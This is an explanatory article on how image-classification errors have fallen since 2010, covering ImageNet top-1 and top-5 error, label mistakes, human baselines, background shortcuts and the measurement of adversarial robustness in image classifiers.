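# How errors in image recognition have fallen since 2010, and what more data and new architectures contributed

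## What kinds of mistake are at issue, and how is each measured?

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. A classifier takes in the picture as a grid of numbers, usually three brightness values (red, green and blue) for each pixel, and gives each category a score. The category with the highest score is its answer. Engineers start with a very large formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters. They train it on photographs with known labels, using an automatic procedure that adjusts the parameters slightly so that the correct category scores higher. They then count how often the classifier is wrong on photographs that were not used in training.

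Image recognition errors have fallen a lot since 2010. How much they have fallen, and why, depends on which mistakes one counts and how.

### ImageNet, top-1 error and top-5 error

Most figures in the field come from ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs arranged by WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) puts its size at 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. However, "ImageNet" usually means the subset used in a yearly competition that began in 2010. From 2012 on, that subset had 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. The pictures came from Flickr and other search engines, and paid crowd workers voted on whether each one showed its intended category. No category contains another, but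 some are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. The competition made rival methods directly comparable because every group trained on the same data and faced the same test, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out.

Each photograph carries exactly one label, even if it shows several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture with the label "strawberry" that contains both a strawberry and an apple; a classifier has no way to tell which of the two to name. The organisers therefore allowed five guesses. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the classifier's five highest-scoring guesses, and top-1 error is the share whose correct label is not its first guess. If image $i$ has the label $C_i$ and the classifier's guesses are $c_{i1}, \dots, c_{i5}$, then

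$$\text{top-5 error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{j}\, d(c_{ij}, C_i),$$

where $d$ is 0 if guess and label match and 1 if they do not. Top-1 error uses $c_{i1}$ alone. A classifier whose first guess is right on 80 photographs out of 100, and whose five guesses include the label on 95, has a top-1 error of 20% and a top-5 error of 5%. The two scales are easy to confuse, and a top-5 figure from one year next to a top-1 figure from another is worthless as a comparison.

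Either figure is only an estimate. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) distinguish the chance of a wrong answer on a new photograph from the same source, which people care about, from the average error on one finite test set, which they can measure. With 10,000 test images, chance can move the average by about one percentage point either way. Researchers may also have tuned their methods to the test images. This is a risk for ImageNet because most published work reports error on the 50,000 validation images, whose labels are public. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) used them as the test set for most of its experiments. New photographs may also differ systematically from the old ones. Such a difference between training and test images is called a distribution shift. Effective robustness is accuracy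 on shifted images beyond what ordinary test accuracy predicts.

### Convolutional networks, vision transformers and pretraining

A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters at every position in the picture. A filter is a grid of weights, say three pixels by three. The network lays it over one corner, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products, records the sum, and moves the filter along by a pixel. The result is a map of where some simple pattern occurs, such as an edge with a certain slant. The next layer runs filters over those maps and so responds to combinations of patterns. Pooling steps between layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. After enough layers, a single number depends on most of the picture. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever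 and Hinton, describes the network that became known as AlexNet. The network has 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, followed by three layers that do not apply filters position by position and a last step that turns 1,000 scores into probabilities.

A vision transformer first cuts the picture into patches. A picture 224 pixels on a side yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. The patches then exchange information through an operation called attention. For each patch, the network computes a set of weights over all the patches and updates the patch's list with a weighted mixture of the others. Many layers repeat this. A patch with a hoof in it can thus draw on a patch with horns at the far end of the picture in the first layer, whereas in a convolutional network several layers must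 pass before the two can influence the same number. But a convolutional network is built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs, while a vision transformer has to learn most of that from examples.

Engineers can pretrain either kind of network. They train it first on another data set, usually a larger one, and then continue on the data set of interest from the resulting parameters instead of random ones. The first data set may have category labels or captions. Image-text models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions, and can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. A pretrained classifier's good ImageNet score may therefore result from training on far more than ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs.

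### One cow, three mistakes

Take a photograph of a cow on a beach, and a classifier whose categories include cow, horse, sea lion and teapot.

A classifier might mistake a cow on sand for a horse because the cow is far away and backlit. This is an ordinary error, since the sand plays no part and the same dim shape in a meadow would get the same answer. Answering "parasol" for a picture that contains both a cow and a parasol is also scored as an ordinary error if the picture's only label is "cow".

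Suppose a classifier labels a close, clearly visible cow near surf "sea lion", but labels the same cow in a meadow "cow". In its training photographs, cows appeared with grass and sea lions with surf, so its scores depend on the scenery as well as the animal. This is a background error. The scenery is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object.

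In the last case, the classifier labels a photograph correctly, but mislabels it, for example as "teapot", after someone alters the pixels in a pattern designed to fool it. The changes are too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example.

The three kinds of mistake differ in what would correct them. Changing the scenery would correct a background error, removing the alteration would correct an adversarial one, and neither would correct an ordinary one. The wrong answer alone is not enough to tell them apart, so test error, which only counts wrong answers, cannot measure each kind separately. It combines background errors with ordinary ones, and it tends to miss background errors because cows in a test set from the same source as the training set mostly stand on grass too, where the shortcut helps. It excludes adversarial errors because nobody tampers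 with the test photographs.

### The background gap

To isolate background errors one has to change the background and leave the object alone. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a test for this from ImageNet photographs, which they grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. A segmentation program cut out the object. They then pasted it onto a background from another photograph of the same class to make one test set, and onto a background from a photograph of a randomly chosen class to make another. The background gap is accuracy on the same-class set minus accuracy on the random-class set. A classifier with 85% on same-class backgrounds and 75% on random ones has a gap of ten percentage points. (People often describe the gap more loosely, as the accuracy lost when a background typical of another class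 replaces the usual one.)

The comparison uses two sets of pasted pictures because cutting and pasting leaves ragged edges and odd lighting, which could lower accuracy by themselves. A comparison with the untouched photographs would count that damage as reliance on the background. The gap needs to be reported with accuracy, because a classifier that scores 40% on both sets is poor even though its gap is zero.

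### Threat models and robust accuracy

A claim that a network is "robust to small changes" means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker is allowed to do. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one, such as "teapot". Capability is typically a limit on the size of the alteration. The most common rule limits how much each colour value of a pixel may change, for example to 8/255, which is eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Another rule limits the combined size of all the changes, so an attacker can concentrate them in a few pixels. Knowledge ranges from full access to the network's parameters to seeing only the answers it returns. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a threat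 model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

Robust accuracy, within a threat model, is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every permitted alteration. If $\Delta$ is the set of permitted alterations and $f$ the classifier,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \text{ for every } \delta\in\Delta\big].$$

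The label $y_i$ is that of the original photograph, which assumes that the alteration is too small to change what the picture shows. Theorists have also used definitions that compare the classifier's answer for the altered picture with its answer for the original, or with the true content of the altered picture. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that all these definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers and small alterations.

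Nobody can check every possible alteration. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and if each may take any of 17 settings (eight steps up, eight down, or no change), the number of variants has about 185,000 digits. Researchers instead run attacks, which are search procedures for a harmful alteration, and count the photographs on which every attack fails. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that this count is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist that nobody has found. A published robust accuracy can therefore fall years later if someone finds a stronger attack, even though the classifier has not changed.

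Two tools have made the figures more comparable. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, as a minimum test for any new defence. Three of the attacks use full knowledge of the network, and the fourth does not. Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. The organisers rerun each evaluation and list a lower accuracy if another attack achieves one. The limit on the change to each pixel is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of tiny pictures, and 4/255 for ImageNet, so scores on the two data sets are not directly comparable. The leaderboard also excludes some kinds of classifier,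 including those with random components, because these features often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust.

### Attack success rate

Some papers instead report attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that an alteration turns wrong. Because the denominator excludes predictions that were already wrong, using this measure can reverse a ranking of models.

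| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original photographs | 900 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 |
| Still correct under attack | 540 | 490 |
| Robust accuracy | 54% | 49% |
| Attack success rate | 360 of 900, or 40% | 210 of 700, or 30% |

A has the better robust accuracy, and B has the better attack success rate. If a photograph misclassified before the attack also counts as misclassified after it, robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. The two measures therefore add up to 100% only for a classifier with perfect ordinary accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024) makes this point in choosing attack success rate as its measure.

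Papers use the term differently. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all test images, which would give A a rate of 36% if only photographs originally classified correctly can count as successes. Xiao and colleagues use the same term for how often a given background changes the answer to the background's own class.

### Average case and worst case

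Test error and the background gap are averages over pictures. Robust accuracy is based on the worst permitted variant of each picture. Suppose that, for every photograph, one permitted alteration in a billion makes a classifier answer wrongly. Random noise would almost never produce that alteration, so average error under noise would be close to zero, but an attacker who could always find it would bring robust accuracy to zero. Halving the classifier's ordinary error without fixing this flaw would leave robust accuracy unchanged. Conversely, a classifier that answers "cow" to every picture has an attack success rate of zero because no alteration can change its answer, even though it is wrong 99.9% of the time when there are 1,000 equally common categories.

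Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving the picture unchanged is a permitted alteration. Researchers disagree about whether improving one also tends to lower the other in practice. *VanillaBench* (2026) cites theoretical work that treats this trade-off as inherent and other work that claims better training can reconcile the two.

### Percentage points and proportions

Suppose, again with invented figures, that error falls from 28% to 16% in an early period and from 4% to 2% in a later one. The early fall is six times as large in percentage points (12 against 2), but the later fall is larger as a proportion of the starting error (50% against 43%). The fall in percentage points is the number of additional photographs per hundred that are classified correctly. The proportional fall is the share of the remaining error that a method removed, so it suits comparisons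 between periods that began with a lot of error and periods that began with little.

However, proportional falls in error are misleading when the error rate is close to the minimum set by mistakes in the test labels. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will still show an error rate of about 1%. A fall from 4% to 2% then removes two thirds of the removable error, and a further halving, to 1%, would remove the rest.

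### Four causes of improvement

When a new classifier beats an old one, up to four things have usually changed at once.

- **Data.** The training set may be larger, or it may contain different pictures, and these are separate changes: ten million more cows on grass would do little for the cow on the beach.
- **Model size.** The design stays as it was, with more layers or wider ones, and so more parameters.
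- **Architecture.** The network computes something of a different form, as when attention between patches replaces filters.
- **Training recipe.** This covers everything else about training: the objective, the length of the schedule, random crops and flips of the pictures, penalties against overfitting. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on images attacked afresh at each step, belongs here.

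Computation is not a fifth cause. It is the bill for the others, since more data, larger models and longer schedules all consume it.

Separating the causes requires varying one while holding the others fixed. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) did roughly this in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* by training 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of parameters from 36 million to 266 million, added or withheld a million synthetic images, and switched between two training objectives, among other changes. Because every network came from one convolutional family, the experiment can show a good deal about the effects of data, model size and training method, but very little about architecture.

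Even a well-controlled experiment may not show how much of an improvement to credit to data and how much to model size. Suppose the error rate is 30%, and that more data alone would reduce it to 27%, a larger model alone to 28%, and both together to 20%. The separate effects add up to five percentage points, but the joint effect is ten. The other five points come from the combination, and how they are divided between data and size depends on which change is counted first.

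## How far have ordinary recognition errors fallen, and which ones remain?

The winning entry's top-5 error in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010, the first year, to 2.25% in 2017. The top-5 rule counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses is right. By 2017 this left few errors to measure, and the rule had always been lenient on classes that look alike. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of turtles, which have five ImageNet classes, so a classifier that lists all five whenever it detects a turtle is never wrong about one. Researchers moved to top-1 error, which had fallen to 9.0% by 2022, a result papers usually report as 91.0% accuracy.

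### The best results by year

| Year | System | Error | Data | Architecture | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC team | 28.2% top-5 | About 1.2 million labelled photographs | Hand-designed measures of edges and texture, then a simple classifier | – |
| 2011 | Xerox team | 25.8% top-5 | Same size, 321 different classes | More detailed statistics of such measures | – |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% top-5 | Same size, 90 different classes | Convolutional network with 60 million parameters | Graphics processors; dropout (switching off random units during training) |
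| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% top-5 | No change | Several large convolutional networks | Average of the networks' scores |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% top-5 | No change | Deeper and wider, with filters of several sizes side by side | – |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% top-5 | No change | Up to 152 layers, with connections that skip layers | Average over several networks |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% top-5 | No change | Blocks that reweight the filter maps for each picture | Average over several networks, scales and crops |
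| 2022 | CoCa | 9.0% top-1 | Google's private JFT photographs and captioned web images, then ImageNet | Vision transformer with a part that writes text | Pretraining on matching and writing captions |

The results up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, the 2015 result from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), and the 2017 result from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017). These are competition results on withheld test images, whereas the CoCa figure is for the public validation images. On the validation images, a single network from the 2017 winners had a top-5 error of 4.5% and a top-1 error of 18.7%, so top-1 error roughly halved between 2017 and 2022. Larger input images may explain part of that drop, since they alone took 1.7 points off ResNet's top-1 error.

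The winning entry's error fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014, even though the training photographs stayed the same. Extra photographs helped only a little at that stage, lowering AlexNet's error from 16.4% to 15.3% and the 2013 winner's from 11.7% to 11.2%.

Two papers since 2022 claim to have beaten CoCa's 91.0% on ImageNet. *OmniVec* (2023), whose system shares one network between images, video, text and other inputs, reports 92.4%, and its successor *OmniVec2* (2025) reports 93.6%. Both figures come from the systems' developers. *VanillaBench* still used 91.0% as the best ImageNet result in 2026, but this is weak evidence against the newer claims, because it took the figure from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results, and wrongly listed CoCa among the models without extra training data. One of its charts also uses a reference line at 93.58%. It is safest to treat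 91.0% as the established record and 93.6% as the highest claim.

### AlexNet's jump, in years

The runner-up to AlexNet in 2012 used the older kind of method and had an error rate of 26.2%, almost ten points higher than AlexNet's on the same photographs. AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of technological progress, converted this jump into years of earlier progress in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. It found that the jump equaled three years of earlier progress when measured by the raw error rate, four by its logarithm, and six by its reciprocal.

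The winners' error rates reproduce all three answers. If $f$ is the chosen scale, the number of years is

$$\frac{f(16.4)-f(25.8)}{f(25.8)-f(28.2)}-1,$$

where the numerator is AlexNet's improvement, the denominator is the improvement of the year before, and the 1 stands for the year that actually passed. On the raw scale, 9.4 points divided by 2.4 points, minus one, gives 2.9 years. The logarithm gives 4.1 and the reciprocal 5.7.

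Steady progress means something different on each scale. On the raw scale, error falls by the same number of percentage points each year, which would have brought it to zero around 2022. On the logarithmic scale, it falls by the same proportion each year. AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible, because going from 50% to 49% should be easier than going from 2% to 1%. But there had been only two competitions before AlexNet, and all three curves fit two points exactly, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

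The earlier rate of progress is uncertain because the organisers changed about a third of the classes between 2010 and 2011. If easier classes accounted for half of that year's 2.4-point fall in error, AlexNet's improvement in percentage points would equal about seven years of earlier progress instead of three.

### The human error rate of 5.1%

The human top-5 error usually cited in comparisons, 5.1%, is one person's result. Russakovsky and colleagues tested two annotators, who picked five classes for each picture from an on-screen list of all 1,000, with 13 example photographs per class. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. The other practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. The second annotator had not considered the right class in nearly half of these mistakes.

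The annotator's 5.1% error rate was measured on 1,500 images, so chance could move it by about one percentage point either way. ResNet, which is often said to have overtaken people in 2015, had an error rate of 3.57%. That is 1.5 points lower, so ResNet probably did outperform this one annotator. But the annotator's error rate is not typical of ordinary people. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five people without training try the task, and their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet had already beaten that median in 2012.

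GoogLeNet and the annotator with the 5.1% error also failed on different pictures. Fine distinctions between animals, mostly breeds and species, caused 37% of the person's mistakes and 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, caused 21% of GoogLeNet's mistakes and none of the person's. Colour or contrast filters on photographs caused another 13% of GoogLeNet's. Pictures of several objects caused 24% of GoogLeNet's mistakes and 16% of the person's.

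### Several objects, overlapping classes and wrong labels

Pictures of several objects are a problem because of how ImageNet got its labels. Crowd workers saw a grid of search results for one class name and ticked every picture that contained the class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other 999 were. The search query therefore determined the label, and the workers could only accept or reject it.

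Tsipras and colleagues had people label 10,000 validation photographs again, this time by choosing among several plausible labels. More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from several classes, and the official label often did not name the main object. Shankar and colleagues show a wedding picture labeled "picket fence" even though a groom and a gown are in the foreground.

Even a picture of a single object can fit more than one ImageNet class. ImageNet has separate classes for "rifle" and "assault rifle", and for "laptop" and "notebook computer". Its class "tusker" covers any animal with visible tusks, which includes most pictures of African elephants. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes on which even the best networks of the time scored below 40%, because they could do little better than guess between the two. Other pictures don't show enough to determine the label,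 such as a shore that could belong to a lake or the sea.

The same procedure let plain errors through. A worker who sees a grid of snakes under the name of one species tends to accept a similar species too. When Tsipras and colleagues repeated the original question with other class names, workers accepted some other class at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs. The labels are also inconsistent. Earlier studies had found exact copies of validation photographs in the training set. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) counted 797 such photographs among the 50,000 validation photographs and found that every one has a different label in the training set.

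### Counting every correct label

The remedy is to give each photograph a set of correct labels and to accept any of them. If $L_i$ is the set for image $i$ and $c_i$ is the classifier's single guess,

$$\text{multi-label accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i\in L_i].$$

To build these sets, Shankar and colleagues collected the first guesses of 72 networks on 40,683 photographs, about half from the ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer replica of it. Three of the researchers then judged all 182,597 distinct guesses. Of the ImageNet photographs, 18.2% had more than one correct label. The median network's top-1 accuracy was 8.9 points lower than its multi-label accuracy, and its top-5 accuracy was 7.4 points higher, so top-1 error had substantially overstated the networks' mistakes and top-5 error had understated them.

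They also tried to improve on the old figure for human performance. Five of the researchers trained for about two months, wrote a guide to the difficult classes and consulted a dog-show judge. Each then labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, with 100 example pictures per class for reference. The ImageNet results were as follows.

| | All 1,000 classes | The 590 classes of objects |
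|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a common older network | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| Best network of early 2020 | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Lowest-scoring human | 91.9% | 97.0% |
| Highest-scoring human | 97.3% | 99.1% |

The best network made more than five times as many errors on objects as the best person. People did worse on animals, which lowered their overall scores. All five people got the same ten of the 2,000 pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 pictures wrong, and 19 of those showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

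One weakness is that three of the five people, including the one who scored 99.1%, had seen the test pictures while judging the networks' guesses. Those three waited six months before starting their training, and the two who had never seen the pictures still scored 98.8% on objects, so memory probably explains little of the gap.

The gap did not last. Vasudevan and colleagues rescored the best overall human from this experiment against Greedy Soups, a 2022 network made by averaging the parameters of several networks. On all classes, the network scored 98.6% and the person 97.4%. On objects, the person was still ahead by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of roughly one picture out of about 590.

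### Looking at the remaining errors one by one

A multi-label set built from older networks' guesses lacks any correct label that none of those networks gave. A better network may then be marked wrong for a correct answer, such as calling an unbaked bagel a bagel when the only accepted label is "dough". Vasudevan and colleagues therefore reviewed every apparent mistake made by ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. It made 676 on the 20,000 ImageNet photographs with multiple labels.

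The five authors acted as the panel. They compared each picture with others of its class and searched the web where that helped. In one case they identified the city from a bridge behind a yellow car, then confirmed from pictures of the city's taxis that "taxi" was correct. Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 378 were real. In the other 298 (44%), the network was right, the case was undecidable, or the label was faulty.

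In 64% of the real errors, the network confused two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14%, the object had no ImageNet class and the network chose the nearest one, as when it called a chinchilla a hamster. In a further 14%, it named something that was absent or quite unlike the labelled object, in some cases apparently because of the surroundings. In the remaining 8%, the object was an unusual example of its class.

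The panel also rated 155 of the 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knows the classes would find them obviously wrong, as with "jigsaw puzzle" for a picture of dough. So fewer than a quarter of the 676 apparent mistakes were major. The five panel members, four of them at Google, were judging a Google network, but they published their rating of every picture.

Greedy Soups, with a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%, made 249 real mistakes, of which 36% were major. The severity of its mistakes did not differ significantly from ViT-3B's. Better networks were making fewer mistakes of every sort, with no sign that major mistakes were disappearing faster than minor ones. The panel built a small test called ImageNet-M from 68 images on which at least three of four strong networks had made major mistakes. CoCa classified 42 of them correctly, while most networks from AlexNet to the ResNets classified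 between 10 and 25 correctly.

### Scores above what correct answers can earn

Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that this inspection covered only answers that had been counted as wrong. If a network's wrong answer matches an error in the label, it counts as correct, so the inspection would have missed it.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, removed it by annotating all 50,000 validation photographs from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that stands out at first viewing, and could consult suggestions from several models. They traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and corrected the label to sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong: 3.8% of photographs show nothing from any ImageNet class, 5.5% show a single class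 other than the official one, and 2.8% show several classes, none of them the official one. A third of the photographs have more than one correct label.

If that is right, a classifier that names only things actually in the picture can match the official label on at most 88% of the photographs. CoCa matched it on 91%, so at least 1,500 of the 45,500 answers counted as correct must be wrong. A score of 93.6% would require at least 2,800 such answers, nearly half of all the mislabelled photographs. A network can match wrong labels because its training labels came from the same searches and the same kind of vote, so it can learn the typical errors of that process along with the classes. Similarly, Tsipras and colleagues found in 2020 that on pictures with several objects, networks matched the official label far more often than expected by chance, even where people considered another object the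 main one.

The 12% is open to dispute. The annotators were not wildlife experts, their final round of checks was still under way, and a rule that covers only conspicuous objects may count some correct labels for inconspicuous ones as wrong. In an earlier trial on difficult pictures, the annotators accepted the language model GPT-4o's label in about half of the cases where it differed from their own. Other estimates are lower. Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 wrong labels in 1,500, and Vasudevan and colleagues cite an estimate of 5.8%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports an earlier round of the same re-annotation, covering 625 classes, in which about 5% of photographs had no valid class.

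The argument does not depend entirely on the 12%, however. According to Shankar and colleagues, 18.2% of photographs have several correct labels, 2.3 on average. Even if no label were wrong, a classifier that always gave a correct answer, but chose at random where there were several, would score only about 90%. Naming the most prominent object would help, but the official label is often a different one. Somewhere around 90%, further gains in top-1 accuracy start to depend on guessing which label, correct or not, the search engine supplied.

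Pictures that good classifiers get wrong are disproportionately ones with bad labels, so collecting them into a harder test raises the share of bad labels. ImageNet-Hard is such a test, with 10,980 pictures, half of them from ImageNet. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checked the ImageNet half against the new annotations and found that 32% of the pictures with a settled annotation had no correct label.

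Top-1 accuracy can still separate networks that are far apart, but it can rank the best ones in the wrong order. It rose almost in a straight line with multi-label accuracy across the 72 networks of 2020, and the 13.5-point gap between ResNet-50 (76.0%) and ViT-3B (89.5%) corresponds to 13 points on the corrected multi-label set. Volkov and colleagues compared EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels, with SigLIP2-g, an image-text model, leaving out the photographs with no valid class. EfficientNetV2 leads by 87.1% to 86.7% on the original labels, but SigLIP2-g leads by 89.0% to 88.2% on the new ones.

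## Why do classifiers mistake the background for the object, and do they still?

Classifiers use the background because training rewards them for using anything that helps predict the label, which is also why they reproduce ImageNet's labelling errors. Training lowers a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class, and this penalty does not depend on which pixels the network used. If most cows in the training set stand on grass, a network that counts grass as evidence for "cow" gets a lower average penalty than one that uses only the animal.

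Let $o$ be the appearance of the object and $b$ the scenery, and suppose that the two vary independently within each class. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid o,b)}{P(\text{sea lion}\mid o,b)}=\log\frac{P(o\mid\text{cow})}{P(o\mid\text{sea lion})}+\log\frac{P(b\mid\text{cow})}{P(b\mid\text{sea lion})}+\log\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{sea lion})}.$$

The terms on the right are the evidence from the object, the evidence from the scenery, and the relative frequency of the classes. The cow on the beach can serve as an example, with invented numbers. A distant, backlit shape is four times as likely for a cow as for a sea lion, surf is 20 times as likely behind a sea lion, and the two classes are equally common. The odds are 5 to 1 for "sea lion", and that answer would be right for five out of six training photographs like this one. If the cow is close and its shape is 1,000 times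 as likely for a cow, the odds are 50 to 1 for "cow" despite the surf. So scenery matters most when the object is hard to make out. Relying on it does harm when the link between class and scenery is weaker in the test pictures than in training.

Trained networks combine the two kinds of evidence in much this way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that, on pictures of birds pasted onto landscapes, a network's class scores were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the landscape alone.

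### Planted and natural shortcuts

The best-known example of a background shortcut is a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built it in 2016 and deliberately chose training photographs that would make it fail this way. They wanted to find out whether people would notice the flaw once they saw which pixels had determined the answer. Because the shortcut was planted, the example is not evidence of how often shortcuts arise by themselves.

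Correlations between a label and other things in the image can arise without anyone building them in. Kirichenko and colleagues list several that other researchers had found: most ImageNet photographs labeled "butterfly" also show flowers, most labeled "tench" show an angler holding the fish, and networks trained to detect pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their chest X-rays.

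In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona tested classifiers on animal pictures from camera traps. These are automatic cameras fixed in one spot, so all the pictures from one camera share a background. The classifiers did much worse at locations missing from their training data. But a new location also changes the light, distance and angle, so the drop can't be attributed to the background alone.

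### ImageNet-9: the same objects on other backgrounds

The nine-class test ImageNet-9 avoids this problem by moving the same cut-out objects between backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues first checked how well the background alone predicts the class. They removed the object, filled the hole with copies of a strip of the background, and trained networks on the result. These networks classified 40% to 50% of test pictures correctly, even when those were ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 11%. The size of the filled hole may explain a little of this accuracy, because a network trained on objects alone scored about 23% on pictures with the object removed.

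Results from two copies of the ResNet-50 design show how the background gap works. One was trained on all of ImageNet's classes and the other only on photographs from the nine broad classes.

| ResNet-50, accuracy on | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Objects on another background of the same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
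| Objects on a background of a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The ImageNet copy's accuracy is 19.9 points lower on random backgrounds than on the untouched photographs. Pasting the object onto a background of the same class accounts for 13.9 of those points, and the wrong scenery accounts for the other 6.0. The two copies do equally well on untouched photographs, but one has more than twice the background gap of the other.

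Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain it. They tested whether having to tell 120 breeds of dog apart forces a network to look at the dog, by training networks on the same pictures divided into nine to 144 classes. The finest division reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adversarial training did not help.

They also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the nine-class network answer with the background's class. This figure is not an error rate, although people sometimes quote it as one, because each object was tested against a large number of backgrounds. Most backgrounds had this effect on few objects. The most effective insect background made the network label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

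In unaltered photographs, the background helps far more often than it hurts. A network classified about 35% of the test photographs correctly as they were, but wrongly once the object was placed on a random background. The original background appeared to cause an error in only 3%, where the network named the object correctly on a random background but gave the background's class on the original one. Ignoring the background would therefore lower a network's accuracy on test photographs from the same source as its training set, which is why ordinary training does not teach it to.

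Training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds closed the gap. A network trained this way scored 71.3% on same-class backgrounds and 71.5% on random ones, whereas a network trained on the same number of ordinary photographs scored 73.8% and 53.6%. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. A network trained on objects pasted onto matching backgrounds scored only 75.0% on untouched photographs, so most of the loss came from training on ragged cut-outs, and less than two points came from losing the background as a clue.

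More accurate networks generally had smaller gaps. Among five networks trained on ImageNet, the gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate and 7.8 for the most accurate, although ResNet-50, which ranked in the middle for accuracy, had the smallest. The more accurate networks lost fewer points when the background was wrong, even though they were better at guessing the class from the background alone (20.6% for the best against 15.7% for the weakest).

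### More photographs, and photographs with captions

More data of the same kind did little to narrow the gap. When Xiao and colleagues varied the number of training photographs sixteenfold, accuracy rose with more photographs on every version of the test, but the gap barely changed. One comparison in their full results showed a larger effect: about four times as many photographs reduced ResNet-50's gap from 20.2 to 14.3 points. A sizeable gap still remained, as one would expect if the extra photographs repeat the same pairings of animals and places.

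Image-text models such as CLIP train on captioned pictures from the web, which are more numerous and varied than ImageNet's. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, report that CLIP's version of ResNet-50 correctly classified 81.1% of the ImageNet-9 pictures with random backgrounds, about five percentage points more than the ImageNet-trained version. A large CLIP vision transformer reached 91.9%. The CLIP models therefore make fewer errors on pictures with random backgrounds, but calculating their background gap would also require the corresponding scores for same-class backgrounds.

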